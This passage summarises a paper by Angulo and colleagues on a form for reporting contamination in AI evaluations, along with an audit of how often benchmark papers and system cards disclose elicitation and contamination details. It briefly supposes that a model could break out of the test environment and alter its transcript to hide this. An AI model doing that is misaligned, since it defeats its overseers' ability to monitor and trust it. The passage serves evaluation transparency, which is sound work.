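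| Derivative contamination | Not controlled. The team adapted some goals from public jailbreak collections. |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable. No goal depends on later events. |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled. The team didn't compare familiar attack steps with unfamiliar ones. |
| Acquired contamination | Unknown. Web search was off, the team removed any answer files and read the transcripts, but nobody monitored the test environment from outside. |
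| Regeneration | The team writes new goals every year but keeps its method private. Readers should not compare these scores with results from after 2027. |

The form allows "unknown" as an answer because outsiders often can't find out what a company trained on. Angulo and colleagues ask people who answer "unknown" to give a reason, since "nobody outside the company can check" is very different from "we didn't look". In this example, a reader can see that the team could have tested for distributional contamination and didn't.

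In the entry for acquired contamination, the team can write "controlled" only if it has evidence from outside the test environment, such as a record of network traffic. The transcript alone can't prove that the model stayed inside, because a model that breaks out might also alter the transcript.

A team can write "controlled" without good evidence. Angulo and colleagues provide a program that flags some weak entries, and it flags their own worked example, which lists acquired contamination as controlled despite having no outside monitoring. They also warn that teams could fill in the form instead of actually controlling contamination.

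The two outsiders who coded documents for Angulo and colleagues also recorded how much of this information people already publish. They read benchmark papers, third-party evaluations and system cards (the reports companies release with their models). Of the 38 documents in the results, 13% fully reported the elicitation budget, 39% gave separate results for different strata, and 11% stated whether anyone could regenerate the test. None addressed all five types of contamination.

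Of the documents, 92% gave at least some information about elicitation, but only 13% reported it fully. To count as full reporting, a document had to identify the testing software and give at least two further details, such as its version or the number of attempts. None of the 12 system cards did so. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document, so reporting on safety tests could be better or worse.

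The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight questions, with a median of 0.21. Kappa was low partly because some kinds of disclosure are very rare. On derivative contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of the documents, but kappa was 0.00 because almost none of the documents contained anything on the subject.

One author settled the disputed answers before calculating the disclosure rates, so figures such as the 13% depend partly on that person's judgement. Teams filling in the form for their own tests should find it easier than the coders did, because they already know which software they used and how many attempts they made. Angulo and colleagues haven't yet tested whether teams can fill it in consistently.
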